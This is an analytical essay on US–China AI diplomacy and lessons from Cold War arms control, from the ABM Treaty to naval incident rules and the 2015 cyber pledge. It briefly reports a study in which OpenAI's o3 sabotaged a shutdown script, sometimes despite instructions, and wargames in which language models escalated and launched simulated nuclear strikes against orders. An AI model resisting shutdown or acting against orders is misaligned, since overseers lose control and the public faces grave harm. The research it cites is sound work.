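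China's position may have changed in one respect. In his published remarks, Xi repeated that nuclear weapons should eventually disappear, but left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate. The Arms Control Association noticed the omission, which may signal flexibility, or Xi may only have been brief. Trump's comments that morning suggest that the disparity in arsenals still matters to China in private. He told Fox News that when he asks the Chinese to stop building, they ask whether he will give up 2,000 weapons. He added, "You only need about ten", which is closer to the thinking behind China's old, small arsenal than to American policy. He then said that deep cuts would be hard for him.

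The understanding also depends heavily on the men who reached it. Ma warned in May that it would last only as long as both presidents were strong enough at home to protect it, and he named the American midterm elections as a risk. Trump's party lost control of Congress in those elections, two weeks before Shenzhen. A concept in Adler's sense would have a better chance of outlasting a presidency, because officials and experts would hold it too.

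### What a concept of stability for AI would contain

In nuclear theory, stability depends on whether either side would gain by striking first or building more weapons. For AI, specialists would have to work out what counts as a dangerous first move. It could be a military strike launched too soon or in error because of software, or an attempt to build a system so powerful that the rival can never catch up. They would also have to identify which kinds of AI make both countries safer, as hidden submarines did. A model that finds flaws in software is hard to classify because its owner can use it to repair networks or to break into them.

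In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The impact of AI in American armaments on China–US strategic stability"), Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025) apply two terms from nuclear strategy, crisis stability and arms race stability, to military AI. They argue that American military AI could encourage pre-emptive nuclear strikes and make crises escalate, and that it could start a race in intelligent weapons while making arsenals less transparent. An American strategist would recognise the categories. But Ding and Jiang apply them to American weapons, and their first recommendation is that China greatly improve its own ability to fight with AI. They also call for global rules and for the two countries to look for common interests.

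In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a concept for the AI race called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They modelled it on mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war it could not survive. Fujimoto and Benz summarise the concept in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026): any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project first.

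Suppose, for illustration, that a successful bid is worth 9 points to a government and a sabotaged one loses it 3. If *q* is the chance that the rival notices and sabotages the project in time, the bid is worth 9(1 − *q*) − 3*q*, or 9 − 12*q*. The government is deterred only if *q* is above 0.75. If a successful bid is worth 27 points, *q* must exceed 0.9. Rivals therefore have to watch each other closely and act early, when the evidence is poor. A government that mistook an ordinary data centre for a bid would attack it, and the victim might hit back. Nuclear theorists would call this risk a problem of crisis stability.

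The proposal still needs a common understanding, because it works only if both governments agree on what an "aggressive bid" is. Beijing would also have to accept that foreigners may sabotage Chinese laboratories, which is hard to reconcile with Wang's right to development.

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, think specialists have not yet done the groundwork. They want AI researchers to help define instability in military AI, and describe experiments that could contribute. In one from 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of rival countries. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models the following year and found that some launched simulated nuclear strikes against orders, and that better reasoning did not remove the problem. All of these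 models are now old, and a simulation is a poor guide to what an army would let software do. Still, Chinese and American laboratories could both measure a model's tendency to escalate, and a common test for it would be a small piece of shared doctrine.

A concept of stability borrowed from nuclear strategy would leave out loss of control. The nuclear theory is mostly about governments that command their own weapons and choose whether to use them. Even if two countries were each sure that the other would gain nothing by attacking, one of them could still build a system it could not stop. The concept also applies poorly to terrorists, who may not care about retaliation.

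Chinese and American experts' views are again closest on nuclear command. The Brookings author sees no major obstacle to a consensus that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and says that the two countries have had constructive talks about cyberattacks on command systems, which could cause an unintended launch. Progress beyond that may be slow. About 17 years passed between the American studies of the mid-1950s and the ABM Treaty. If the two countries' AI specialists began now and took as long, a treaty would come in about 2043.

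## The view that the talks will not or should not lead to limits

People who rely on matching interests and people who want a shared concept of stability disagree about how to reach binding limits. Sceptics doubt that the talks should aim for limits at all, or that they could produce any that would matter.

### An exchange between specialists

In July 2026, two months after Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold a dialogue on AI, MacCarthy and Schonander argued against aiming for limits. They want regular meetings between technical experts from government agencies in both countries, who would share information, plans and research on assessing and reducing the risks of AI models. Neither government would give anything up in return for a concession from the other.

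The experts would begin with a short list of risks that they could treat as technical problems: models that help with cyberattacks, models that make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to build or use, and unreliable output, such as defective code, that could do catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. The two sides would compare how they test models before release, including by "red teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They would also compare ways of making models do what their users intend and of keeping models inside secure environments. Finally, they would discuss how to secure open models, because nobody yet knows how to stop users from removing the safeguards.

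MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude several subjects that other people want to discuss.

| Subject | Why they would leave it out |
|---|---|
| Chip export controls | The question is separate, and even people who want tighter controls can support safety talks |
| Pressure on China to restrict its open models | Beijing would see an attempt to hold its companies back, and Washington promotes open models itself |
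| Chinese access to the best American models | The idea is politically toxic in Washington |
| Trading chips for Chinese restraint | Each side should reduce risks for its own reasons |
| International rules on AI | Governments can pursue them separately if they want to |

They also reject two more ambitious plans. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would somewhat constrain China's AI development and place "modest constraints" on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo does not expect arms control, but thinks the two governments could define red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think even red lines are too much to expect from the next phase of talks.

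People who hold this view expect any understanding that emerges to resemble the Lima sentence. As they see it, Biden and Xi negotiated only when and where to announce it. Each government already thought that humans should control nuclear weapons, and neither made its own restraint depend on the other's.

MacCarthy and Schonander propose almost the reverse of an interest-based limit. They want the two governments to reach a common understanding of a few risks, a small piece of shared risk doctrine, but not to aim for a treaty "or even shared norms".

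### What an exchange leaves untouched

One objection is that sharing test methods does nothing about the race. An invented example shows when this is true. Suppose that a country that tests thoroughly before each release gains 4 points from the accidents this prevents, and that its rival also gains 4 because AI accidents can cross borders. The country that tests loses 6 points from the delay. Neither government tests, since it would lose 6 points to gain 4. If both tested, each would gain 8 points and lose 6, so both would be better off with an agreement they could rely on.

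Suppose the experts meet and teach each other to test faster. If the cost of testing falls to 3, each government tests out of self-interest and neither needs a treaty. If it falls only to 5, neither government tests, even though both would still gain from a binding agreement.

MacCarthy and Schonander answer that red lines and restrictions on releasing models might come "eventually", once the two sides have gradually built some trust. This makes their position less firm than their rejection of treaties suggests. They could add that if the two countries press for limits now, they might lose the exchange as well, since MacCarthy and Schonander think Geneva stalled when the discussion turned to politics and trade.

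Their approach has a precedent. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) describes how, in the 1990s, many strong supporters of binding arms control came to prefer voluntary openness and cooperative projects to reduce nuclear threats. They thought these would work faster than treaties, which needed long negotiations and contentious ratification votes. But the Cold War was over by then, and Washington and Moscow had less to fear from what they showed each other. American and Chinese experts would compare tests for cyberattack skills while each government worried about attacks from the other.

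Meetings also may not build trust. David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, supports regular discussions with China and Russia but warns against turning them into negotiations. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), he thinks more dialogue will probably expose more disagreements, because the countries' goals are incompatible.

### Gray's paradox

Trachtenberg's title comes from *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail*, a 1992 book by the British-born strategist Colin Gray. In it, Gray described an "arms control paradox". Countries build weapons because of their political aims, so hostile countries will reject limits on the weapons that serve their aims against each other. If they become friends, they can easily agree on limits but no longer need them. Trachtenberg points out that the United States has no arms control treaty with Britain or France and doesn't want one.

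Payne (2020), in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*, quotes Gray's conclusion that arms control is "either impossible or unimportant". Gray also denied that negotiations could make hostile governments less hostile. If he was right, Sullivan's hope that a small agreement in Lima would lead to a better understanding was misplaced. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, reaches the same conclusion from cases going back to the 1920s, and accuses American officials of valuing negotiation almost as much as its results.

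Harold Brown, President Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, who negotiated with the Soviets, partly agreed. According to Payne, Brown thought that relations between the two governments shaped the results of their arms talks "much more than the other way around". His wording allows for the talks having some effect on relations, which Gray's paradox does not.

The paradox is also hard to test, because when enemies do sign a treaty, anyone who believes the paradox can call that treaty unimportant. And it leaves out limits that partly work. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) places most agreements between success and failure, and notes that even a partly successful one can make war less likely or less cruel.

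### A cap on a race that both want to win

Michaela Dodge and the physicist Michael Hochberg apply Gray's argument to AI. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think Beijing wants international limits because it is behind and would benefit if everyone else slowed down. They expect that American law would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese ones did not have to. They also doubt that inspectors could find anything to count, since the same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon. (They disclose that Claude largely wrote the part of the article with this example.)

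Limits are hard to agree on when one country is ahead. Suppose American laboratories lead by six months. If both countries froze their models today, the Americans would keep their lead, so China would refuse. A ceiling that American laboratories would reach in six months and Chinese ones in 12 would let the Chinese catch up while the Americans waited, so the United States would refuse. Both would accept a ceiling that neither expected to reach for decades, but it would not restrict what either is doing now.

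This reasoning assumes that each government cares only about its position relative to the other. If both believed that models above the ceiling might escape human control, Washington might give up its six-month lead to avoid that risk, or Beijing might accept staying behind. The sceptics' case is therefore strongest if the governments do not share that fear.

Dodge and Hochberg take loss of control seriously. They cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, the model still sabotaged the script in seven runs. They conclude that finding a way to control the spread of the most advanced models is "incredibly important". Yet they want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and deny China chips, chipmaking tools and expertise.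 This might keep China from obtaining a dangerous model, but it would not address the risk of an American model resisting shutdown.

*No to an AI armistice with China*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that the United States might not notice if China broke a deal, because Beijing dismantled much of the American spy network in China about 15 years ago.

### Chip controls and distillation

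Sceptics can also point to what the two governments do between meetings. On 16 November 2026, the day Trump left for Asia to see Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. Washington already banned sales of the most advanced American AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent computing power from data centres in other countries. The new rule, which took effect at once, requires foreign data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries to identify their end users, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). It also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on.

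A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the next day that the rule runs counter to the two countries' "common understandings", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times reported in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted.

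The other major dispute is about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September, the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, lists six companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, and reports that the agencies counted millions of interactions with American models since late 2024. The agencies said the companies did this "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Bessent threatened sanctions where distillation amounted to theft.

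Beijing called the accusation groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry describes distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The ministry promises "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acts against Chinese companies, but also says China is willing to hold the AI dialogue.

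Distillation makes a limit harder to negotiate because American companies would fear that their rivals could copy what they were forbidden to build. But the accusation that Chinese companies distil American models also weakens one argument against slowing down. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' model development, according to the broadcaster KEYT. If they are right, an American slowdown would slow those companies too, because they would have no better American models to copy. Bessent said in September that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us". If so, the United States could give up some of its lead without being overtaken, although Bessent did not draw that conclusion.

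These disputes have not stopped the two presidents from meeting.

| American step in 2026 | Next meeting between Trump and Xi | What they agreed on AI |
|---|---|---|
| April: the White House accuses China of industrial-scale distillation | Beijing, three weeks later | To hold a dialogue |
| September: the security agencies repeat the charge in more detail | Washington, two weeks later | To set up the dialogue and an incident channel |
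| November: new rule on chips in foreign data centres | Shenzhen, three days later | Human involvement in major military operations, according to Bessent |

The pattern suggests that chip controls and accusations do not prevent talks. But the sceptics deny that the talks can produce limits that require sacrifices, and the pattern does not refute that. Bessent came close to their view when he told CNBC that the agreement on military operations had "nothing to do with competition", as AsiaOne reports. In the same interview, he said that the limits on chips would stay.

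Both governments have also publicly expressed reluctance about limits. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took Trump's comments around the September summit as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. It found Xi more open to setting boundaries, but Beijing had also dismissed the AI industry's calls for a slowdown.

Sceptics treat chip controls as a sign that the rivalry is too intense for the two countries to agree on limits. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American efforts to hold China back are themselves blocking progress towards global AI safety rules. If so, Washington could remove part of the obstacle by relaxing the controls, perhaps in exchange for agreement on a limit.

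However, Beijing may value the chips less than such a trade would require. The United States cleared about ten Chinese companies to each buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, a second-tier AI model. In September, Chinese customs was still blocking the chips, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips. Beijing might still want Nvidia's best chips, which Washington is not offering.

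### Limits between enemies

Critics of Gray usually reply that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missiles and missile defences in 1972, while each had thousands of nuclear warheads for use against the other. Trachtenberg answers that Moscow signed the ABM Treaty to hold back American technology and then carried out its largest build-up of missiles that could destroy American forces.

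Even if Trachtenberg is right about Soviet motives, his answer does not show that the paradox holds. The treaty was clearly important because it held back American missile defences, and two hostile governments signed it. Trachtenberg objects that it was a bad bargain for the United States. That is a reason to negotiate better terms or refuse to sign, but it does not show that rivals cannot agree on anything that matters.

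The 1972 agreements therefore show that hostility alone does not rule out limits, and this should hold for AI too. It also helps that, for now, a limit on the most advanced models would mainly have to bind two countries. But limits were easier to agree on in 1972 because each superpower could already devastate the other, so neither had to accept being permanently behind, whereas a freeze on AI today would preserve an American lead.

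The United States and the Soviet Union saved money by giving up missile defences, which earned nothing. AI models earn money for the companies that sell them, and Washington and Beijing both expect AI to strengthen their economies, so a broad limit would be expensive even if neither side cheated. The Cold War precedent fits better for systems with little commercial value, such as software that launches weapons without a person's approval. The two governments have also found it easiest to agree on those systems.

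## What earlier agreements between rivals show

Proponents of all three views cite the 1972 ABM Treaty. Those who explain agreements by matching interests see it as a case of enemies binding themselves. Adler traces it to an American theory of stability that Moscow adopted, and Trachtenberg thinks Moscow signed it to hold back American technology. Declassified American records and the recollections of Soviet diplomats support parts of each account.

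### Why Moscow signed the ABM Treaty

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. Each could protect two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area per country. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow, and the United States kept a site in North Dakota that Congress soon closed.

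The treaty did not provide for inspectors, so each government used its own satellites and radars to check the other's compliance. Both promised not to interfere with this monitoring or hide things from it. A joint commission discussed complaints and unclear cases.

Soviet leaders had at first opposed the idea. In January 1964 William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, told the Soviet ambassador over lunch that both countries could give up large missile defences, which he thought would cost at least $15–20 billion. The Soviet Union was already building one. Nazarkin (2021), in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, sums up Soviet thinking at the time as "Defense is moral and offense is immoral". Nazarkin, who later led the Soviet delegation in the START I talks, adds that in the long run "American reasons reached Soviet leaders".

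On one reading, this means that Moscow came to accept mutual vulnerability. The best evidence from the time is a cable that Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, sent to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, in December 1971. Soviet negotiators had just proposed an explicit ban on nationwide defences, and Smith called this "evidence" that Moscow accepted the "theory of mutual deterrence". But in a cable six days earlier, Smith's own delegation had suggested that the Soviets might have proposed the broad ban to avoid specific limits on radars and future weapons. Both cables are in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001).

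The other reading is that Moscow wanted to avoid a costly race it might lose. *Soviet Strategic Defenses*, a 1972 American intelligence estimate published by the Office of the Historian, found that the system around Moscow had 64 launchers and could probably stop about 45 incoming objects, including decoys. The United States had several thousand warheads. According to the estimate, the Soviets had in effect recognised by signing the treaty that their defences lagged behind offensive weapons. The CIA had noticed in 1970 that Moscow was scaling back its plans for the system, probably for the same reason.

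The two readings overlap, and even Nazarkin's remark fits both, because the reasons Foster gave over lunch included the price. The evidence for the cost reading is somewhat better because it includes what the Soviets had stopped building, whereas Smith inferred a belief from a negotiating proposal. Neither reading is secure without more Soviet documents.

Nazarkin quotes another Soviet diplomat, Roland Timerbaev, who recalls that the two sides began the talks without agreeing even on the agenda. The Americans mainly wanted to limit missile defences, where the Soviets were making progress, while the Soviets wanted to limit offensive weapons, where the Americans were far ahead. It took them a year and a half to agree to work on both.

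### Washington's conflicting reasons

The White House had not adopted the theory of stability either. In May 1969 Kissinger advised Nixon that a ban on missile defences was "probably not in our interest", because it would make it easier for the Soviet Union to retaliate after an American first strike. He thought this might weaken a president's resolve in a crisis. Under the theory, easier retaliation is the reason to have such a ban. Three years later, Kissinger defended the treaty before Congress partly by arguing that limits on defences reduced the incentive to build more offensive missiles.

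A November 1969 telegram released by the National Security Archive (1969) also told American negotiators to avoid a "lengthy discussion or debate" about strategic ideas at the start of the talks, in case the Soviets concluded that Washington was not interested in concrete issues.

In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the historian John Maurer shows that the officials who supported the treaty wanted opposite things from it. The State Department and the arms control agency thought missile defences were dangerous whoever built them, and wanted a permanent ban. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, wanted to build American defences because they thought these would eventually be much better than Soviet ones. But in August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over money for the first sites, and the vice president broke the tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay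 for a large system soon, so they supported a treaty that would also hold the Soviets to a low level.

They also made sure that the United States could change course later. The treaty allowed research on new kinds of defence and some testing, and it let either country withdraw if "extraordinary events" endangered its supreme interests. This gave officials who wanted a permanent ban immediate limits, while leaving those who wanted a temporary ban a way to end it. Maurer calls the compromise partly a "creative misunderstanding".

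This weakens Adler's argument even for Washington, where it had looked strongest. The theory of stability clearly influenced Smith and his colleagues, but the treaty also needed the support of officials who rejected the theory. The negotiators did have to agree on definitions, and they spent months on what counted as an interceptor, a launcher or a radar, and on whether the treaty covered weapons that did not exist yet.

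### The 1985 dispute over new kinds of defence

In 1971 the Americans wanted the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to restrict future defences, such as lasers. A Soviet negotiator, Aleksandr Shchukin, objected that "prohibiting something unknown" would make the subject of the treaty uncertain. But Nixon forbade his own delegation to discuss future systems in detail, because he wanted to continue research on land-based lasers.

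Four diplomats, two from each side, worked out a compromise. They described a missile defence system as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. The American who suggested "currently" wanted to show that a system could have other parts in future. The four put the rule for new technology in a separate text, Agreed Statement D. If either country created components "based on other physical principles", the two would discuss specific limits on them. Article V of the treaty banned the development, testing and deployment of any system based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

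In 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop a nationwide missile shield, partly based in space. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed testing of new kinds of defence.

The ABM Treaty had two readings, which differed on whether the United States could fire a satellite-mounted laser at a test missile. Under the narrow reading, which both governments had followed before the dispute, Article V banned this because the laser was in space. Under the broad reading, Article V covered only the interceptors, launchers and radars of 1972. The laser would fall under Statement D, so the United States could test it but not deploy it without Soviet agreement. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the text and the negotiating record "fully justified"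 the broad reading, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*.

The Soviet government said the planned tests would violate the treaty, and Smith complained that the new reading would gut it. Several European allies also objected. Secretary of State George Shultz then announced that Washington would keep to the narrow reading in practice, though it still considered the broad one justified (the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*).

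In 1987 Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat, published his own study of what most of the American negotiators had thought they were agreeing to, what the Nixon administration had told the Senate and how both governments had behaved since. He concluded that Sofaer was wrong on all three, and accused him and his colleagues of a "complete and total misrepresentation" of parts of the record, as the Los Angeles Times' *ABM Treaty Mischief Earns Reaganites Another Rap* reports.

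The unclear text made the dispute possible, although it had caused no such dispute for 13 years. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*, a defence of the broad reading, argues that the treaty was "at best ambiguous" about advanced technology and that the Soviet view of key terms was also unclear. That is a fair description, since the text was a compromise between one side that did not want to ban the unknown and another that did not want to discuss it.

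American policy had changed. Reagan said that as SDI developed, his administration realised the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty "could interfere with and set us back". The conflict was not yet urgent. According to internal advice published by the Office of the Historian, the narrow reading was enough for the planned five-year, $26 billion programme, even if Congress funded it in full, so the administration was securing freedom for later tests.

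A clearer statement of purpose would probably not have prevented this. The treaty's first article already banned a defence of the national territory, which Reagan wanted to build. He understood mutual vulnerability and hoped to escape it. The main cause seems to have been a change in interests and in beliefs about what technology could do. The unclear text let the administration pursue its new aim without leaving the treaty.

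The episode still offers some support for the view that limits need a shared concept. Smith, Nunn and the European allies knew what the treaty was for, and their resistance helped keep the broad reading from being used. It also went unused partly because the new defences, as Maurer notes, were not ready for serious testing while Reagan was in office. The Clinton administration dropped the broad reading in 1993.

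A Soviet breach in the same years went differently. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outwards, and this one was far inland. Soviet officials at first claimed it was for tracking objects in space, but in 1989 they admitted the breach and promised to dismantle it. Either side could apply the rule on location using a map and a satellite photograph, whatever it thought about mutual vulnerability.

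### How the treaty ended

The dispute over SDI also held up cuts in offensive weapons, because Moscow refused to sign START I unless Washington promised to stay in the ABM Treaty for a fixed period. At their 1987 summit, both governments promised to observe the treaty "as signed in 1972" while carrying out whatever tests it permitted. Nazarkin calls this a "lip-stick compromise" because each side kept interpreting the wording in its own way. The talks progressed again in September 1989, when Moscow dropped its demand and said it would instead reserve the right to leave START I if Washington violated the ABM Treaty.

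By the late 1990s, many American conservatives thought missile defence technology was ready for serious testing, and they worried about small arsenals in countries such as North Korea. Bill Clinton's administration tried to amend the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to allow a limited defence, but Russia refused. George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the treaty ended six months later. Russia did not carry out the Soviet threat to leave START I.

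Maurer attributes the treaty's 30-year life to the variety of purposes it served, and thinks it ended when the Americans who had wanted a temporary limit no longer needed one. Anyone who thinks agreements depend on matching interests would expect this ending. A shared doctrine might not have saved the treaty, because by 2001 Washington's main worries included other countries' weapons as well as Russia's.

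### Small measures between the superpowers

The two superpowers also agreed on steps that did not limit weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. Both governments feared that a misunderstanding could start a war, and in June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct teletype hotline between Washington and Moscow. Operators tested the line regularly, and the leaders used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. Their successors kept it and replaced the equipment several times.

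In the Accident Measures Agreement of September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Each also promised to tell the other immediately about an accident that might cause a nuclear explosion, and to give notice before testing a missile that would fly beyond its territory towards the other country. Again, both wanted to avoid an accidental war. Neither could inspect the other's safeguards, though each could detect missile tests with its own radars. The agreement outlasted the Soviet Union. It resembles the 2026 channel for AI incidents, except that it specifies what the governments must report.

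The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with the more common danger of American and Soviet ships bumping into each other and aircraft from both sides making threatening passes. According to FAS, the agreement required crews to take steps to avoid collisions, stay out of the other navy's formations and avoid manoeuvres in busy shipping lanes. Ships watching the other side had to keep a safe distance.

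A Naval History and Heritage Command publication attributes the agreement to a "cold-eyed assessment" by both sides that an unplanned clash could start a world war. The two sides therefore shared a motive, whereas the Lima sentence probably depended on two different ones. Each navy could see whether the other followed the rules, and delegations met every year to review the previous year's encounters.

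These measures did not lead to arms limits in any simple way. The treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere followed the hotline by less than two months, but negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958. The accident agreement came out of the same talks as the ABM Treaty. Washington proposed talks on naval incidents in March 1968, but Moscow did not accept until November 1970, a year after the arms talks had begun. The two governments signed the naval agreement the day before the ABM Treaty. They signed another small measure, the *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* (1989), two years after a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles.

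The small measures are better described as accompanying the arms talks, and both became possible when relations improved. The measures may have made limits easier to agree on by giving officials practice in dealing with each other, but that effect is hard to separate from the general improvement in relations. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, instead argues that the naval agreement succeeded because naval staffs discussed practical matters and stayed "out of the political limelight", which let them settle it in two nine-day sessions. If that is right, keeping the agreement separate from larger questions helped it, and linking it to a treaty on weapons might have harmed it.

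The Incidents at Sea agreement (INCSEA) also survived the end of the ABM Treaty. Russian and American officers were still holding their annual review in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). The rules had not prevented every dangerous encounter, however. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* recounts how two Russian attack aircraft flew low and close to an American destroyer in the Baltic in April 2016. The agreement's fiftieth anniversary came three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022) recalled the vodka toasts of ten years earlier and told readers not to expect more.

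### American and Chinese forces at sea and in the air

China and the United States made their first agreement of this kind in January 1998, when they set up regular meetings between officers on military safety at sea. Both governments wanted fewer accidents, but the agreement had no detailed rules for crews to follow, so there was little to check except whether the meetings took place. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans for 11 days.

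China long resisted detailed rules for encounters. According to an account carried by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, Beijing thought such rules would imply a hostile relationship like the one between Washington and Moscow. By 2014 both governments had concluded that they could not reconcile their views of maritime law and could not let an accident ruin their relations. That August, a Chinese fighter flew dangerously close to an American patrol plane, which made Washington more eager to get results.

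The two defence ministries signed the rules that November. The Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) records the legal disagreement in its opening lines, which state that China is a party to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and that the United States, which is not, observes customary international law. Each government could therefore follow the same rules on its own legal grounds, like the people in Sunstein's example who protect a species for different reasons.

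The two sides also wanted different things from the memorandum. According to The National Interest's *MOUs*, Washington hoped to bring China into the international maritime order. In *A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done*, Zhou (2015), an honorary fellow of the Chinese military's academy, valued the memorandum for putting the weaker Chinese forces on somewhat equal terms with the American ones. Beijing also wanted the United States to stop its surveillance flights near the Chinese coast. The Lincoln Daily News reports that Chinese officials raised the flights during the talks and the Americans told them the missions would continue.

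A supplement in September 2015 added rules for aircraft, under which pilots should keep a safe distance and communicate clearly. The Himalayan Times' *China, US stress good manners in avoiding aerial incidents* quotes a clause asking them to avoid "uncivil language or unfriendly physical gestures". Crews can see whether the other side complies, and can film it. But Bonnie Glaser, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told NDTV that an aggressive operator could still ignore the rules and cause an accident.

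The rules govern how close a fighter may fly to a surveillance plane but leave open whether the plane should be there. For this reason, China-US Focus' *The US-China MOU on Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014) predicted that they were unlikely to prevent some future incidents. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade, and China blamed the American flights.

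The meetings have also been fragile. In August 2022 China cancelled the meetings held under the 1998 accord after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024, after Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to restore military contacts. American and Russian naval officers, by contrast, continued their reviews for years after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

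The cancellation, like China's suspension of nuclear talks in 2024, may reflect a wider idea of stability or may just have been an easy way to protest. The 180 intercepts are also ambiguous evidence, because nobody knows how many intercepts there would have been without the rules, or how many would have ended in a collision.

### The 2015 understanding on commercial cyber theft

In September 2015 Obama and Xi each pledged that their governments would not "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to help companies compete, as quoted in SC Media's *China cyber incursions drop, but more focused, report*. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying on governments. Obama wanted to protect American companies from Chinese hackers. Xi was about to make a state visit to Washington, and the United States was threatening sanctions, which he probably agreed to the pledge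 partly to avoid.

The two governments planned regular talks on cybercrime but did not set up inspections, so outsiders had to rely on the hacking that security companies and intelligence agencies detected. The American company FireEye published the best-known count in *Redline Drawn* (2016). It identified 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and June 2016 by 72 groups that it suspected of being based in China. Of the 262 intrusions, 182 were in the United States, according to The Diplomat's *Are Chinese Cyberattacks Against US Targets in Decline* (2016).

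| Month | Intrusions that FireEye recorded |
|---|---|
| April 2014 | More than 70 |
| July 2015 | 40 |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 5 |

Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reports that American security executives and government advisers took the decline as a sign that China was keeping its word. The timing makes this less certain, because the number had already fallen by at least 30 before the pledge. A chart described by Lawfare shows it below ten a month from the autumn of 2015, so most of the remaining fall must have come shortly before or around the signing. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that FireEye's researchers said the decline began long before the accord and had several political and diplomatic causes.

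American pressure was probably one cause. In 2013 FireEye's subsidiary Mandiant publicly identified a Chinese military unit as the source of a large hacking campaign, and in 2014 the United States charged five of the unit's officers. Mandiant's founder, Kevin Mandia, cited the embarrassment from both in NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US*. Xi was also bringing military hacking under central control then, which may have ended some officers' private work for companies. The pledge could still have contributed before anyone signed it, since a government that expects to make a promise may start keeping it early.

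FireEye could count only the intrusions it found, so the numbers would also have fallen if hackers had become more careful. And the count does not separate intrusions the pledge banned from those it allowed. After September 2015, 13 groups remained active, and their targets included semiconductor companies and an American healthcare company. The theft of a chip design looks the same whether the hacker passes it to the military, which the pledge allowed, or to a Chinese manufacturer, which it banned.

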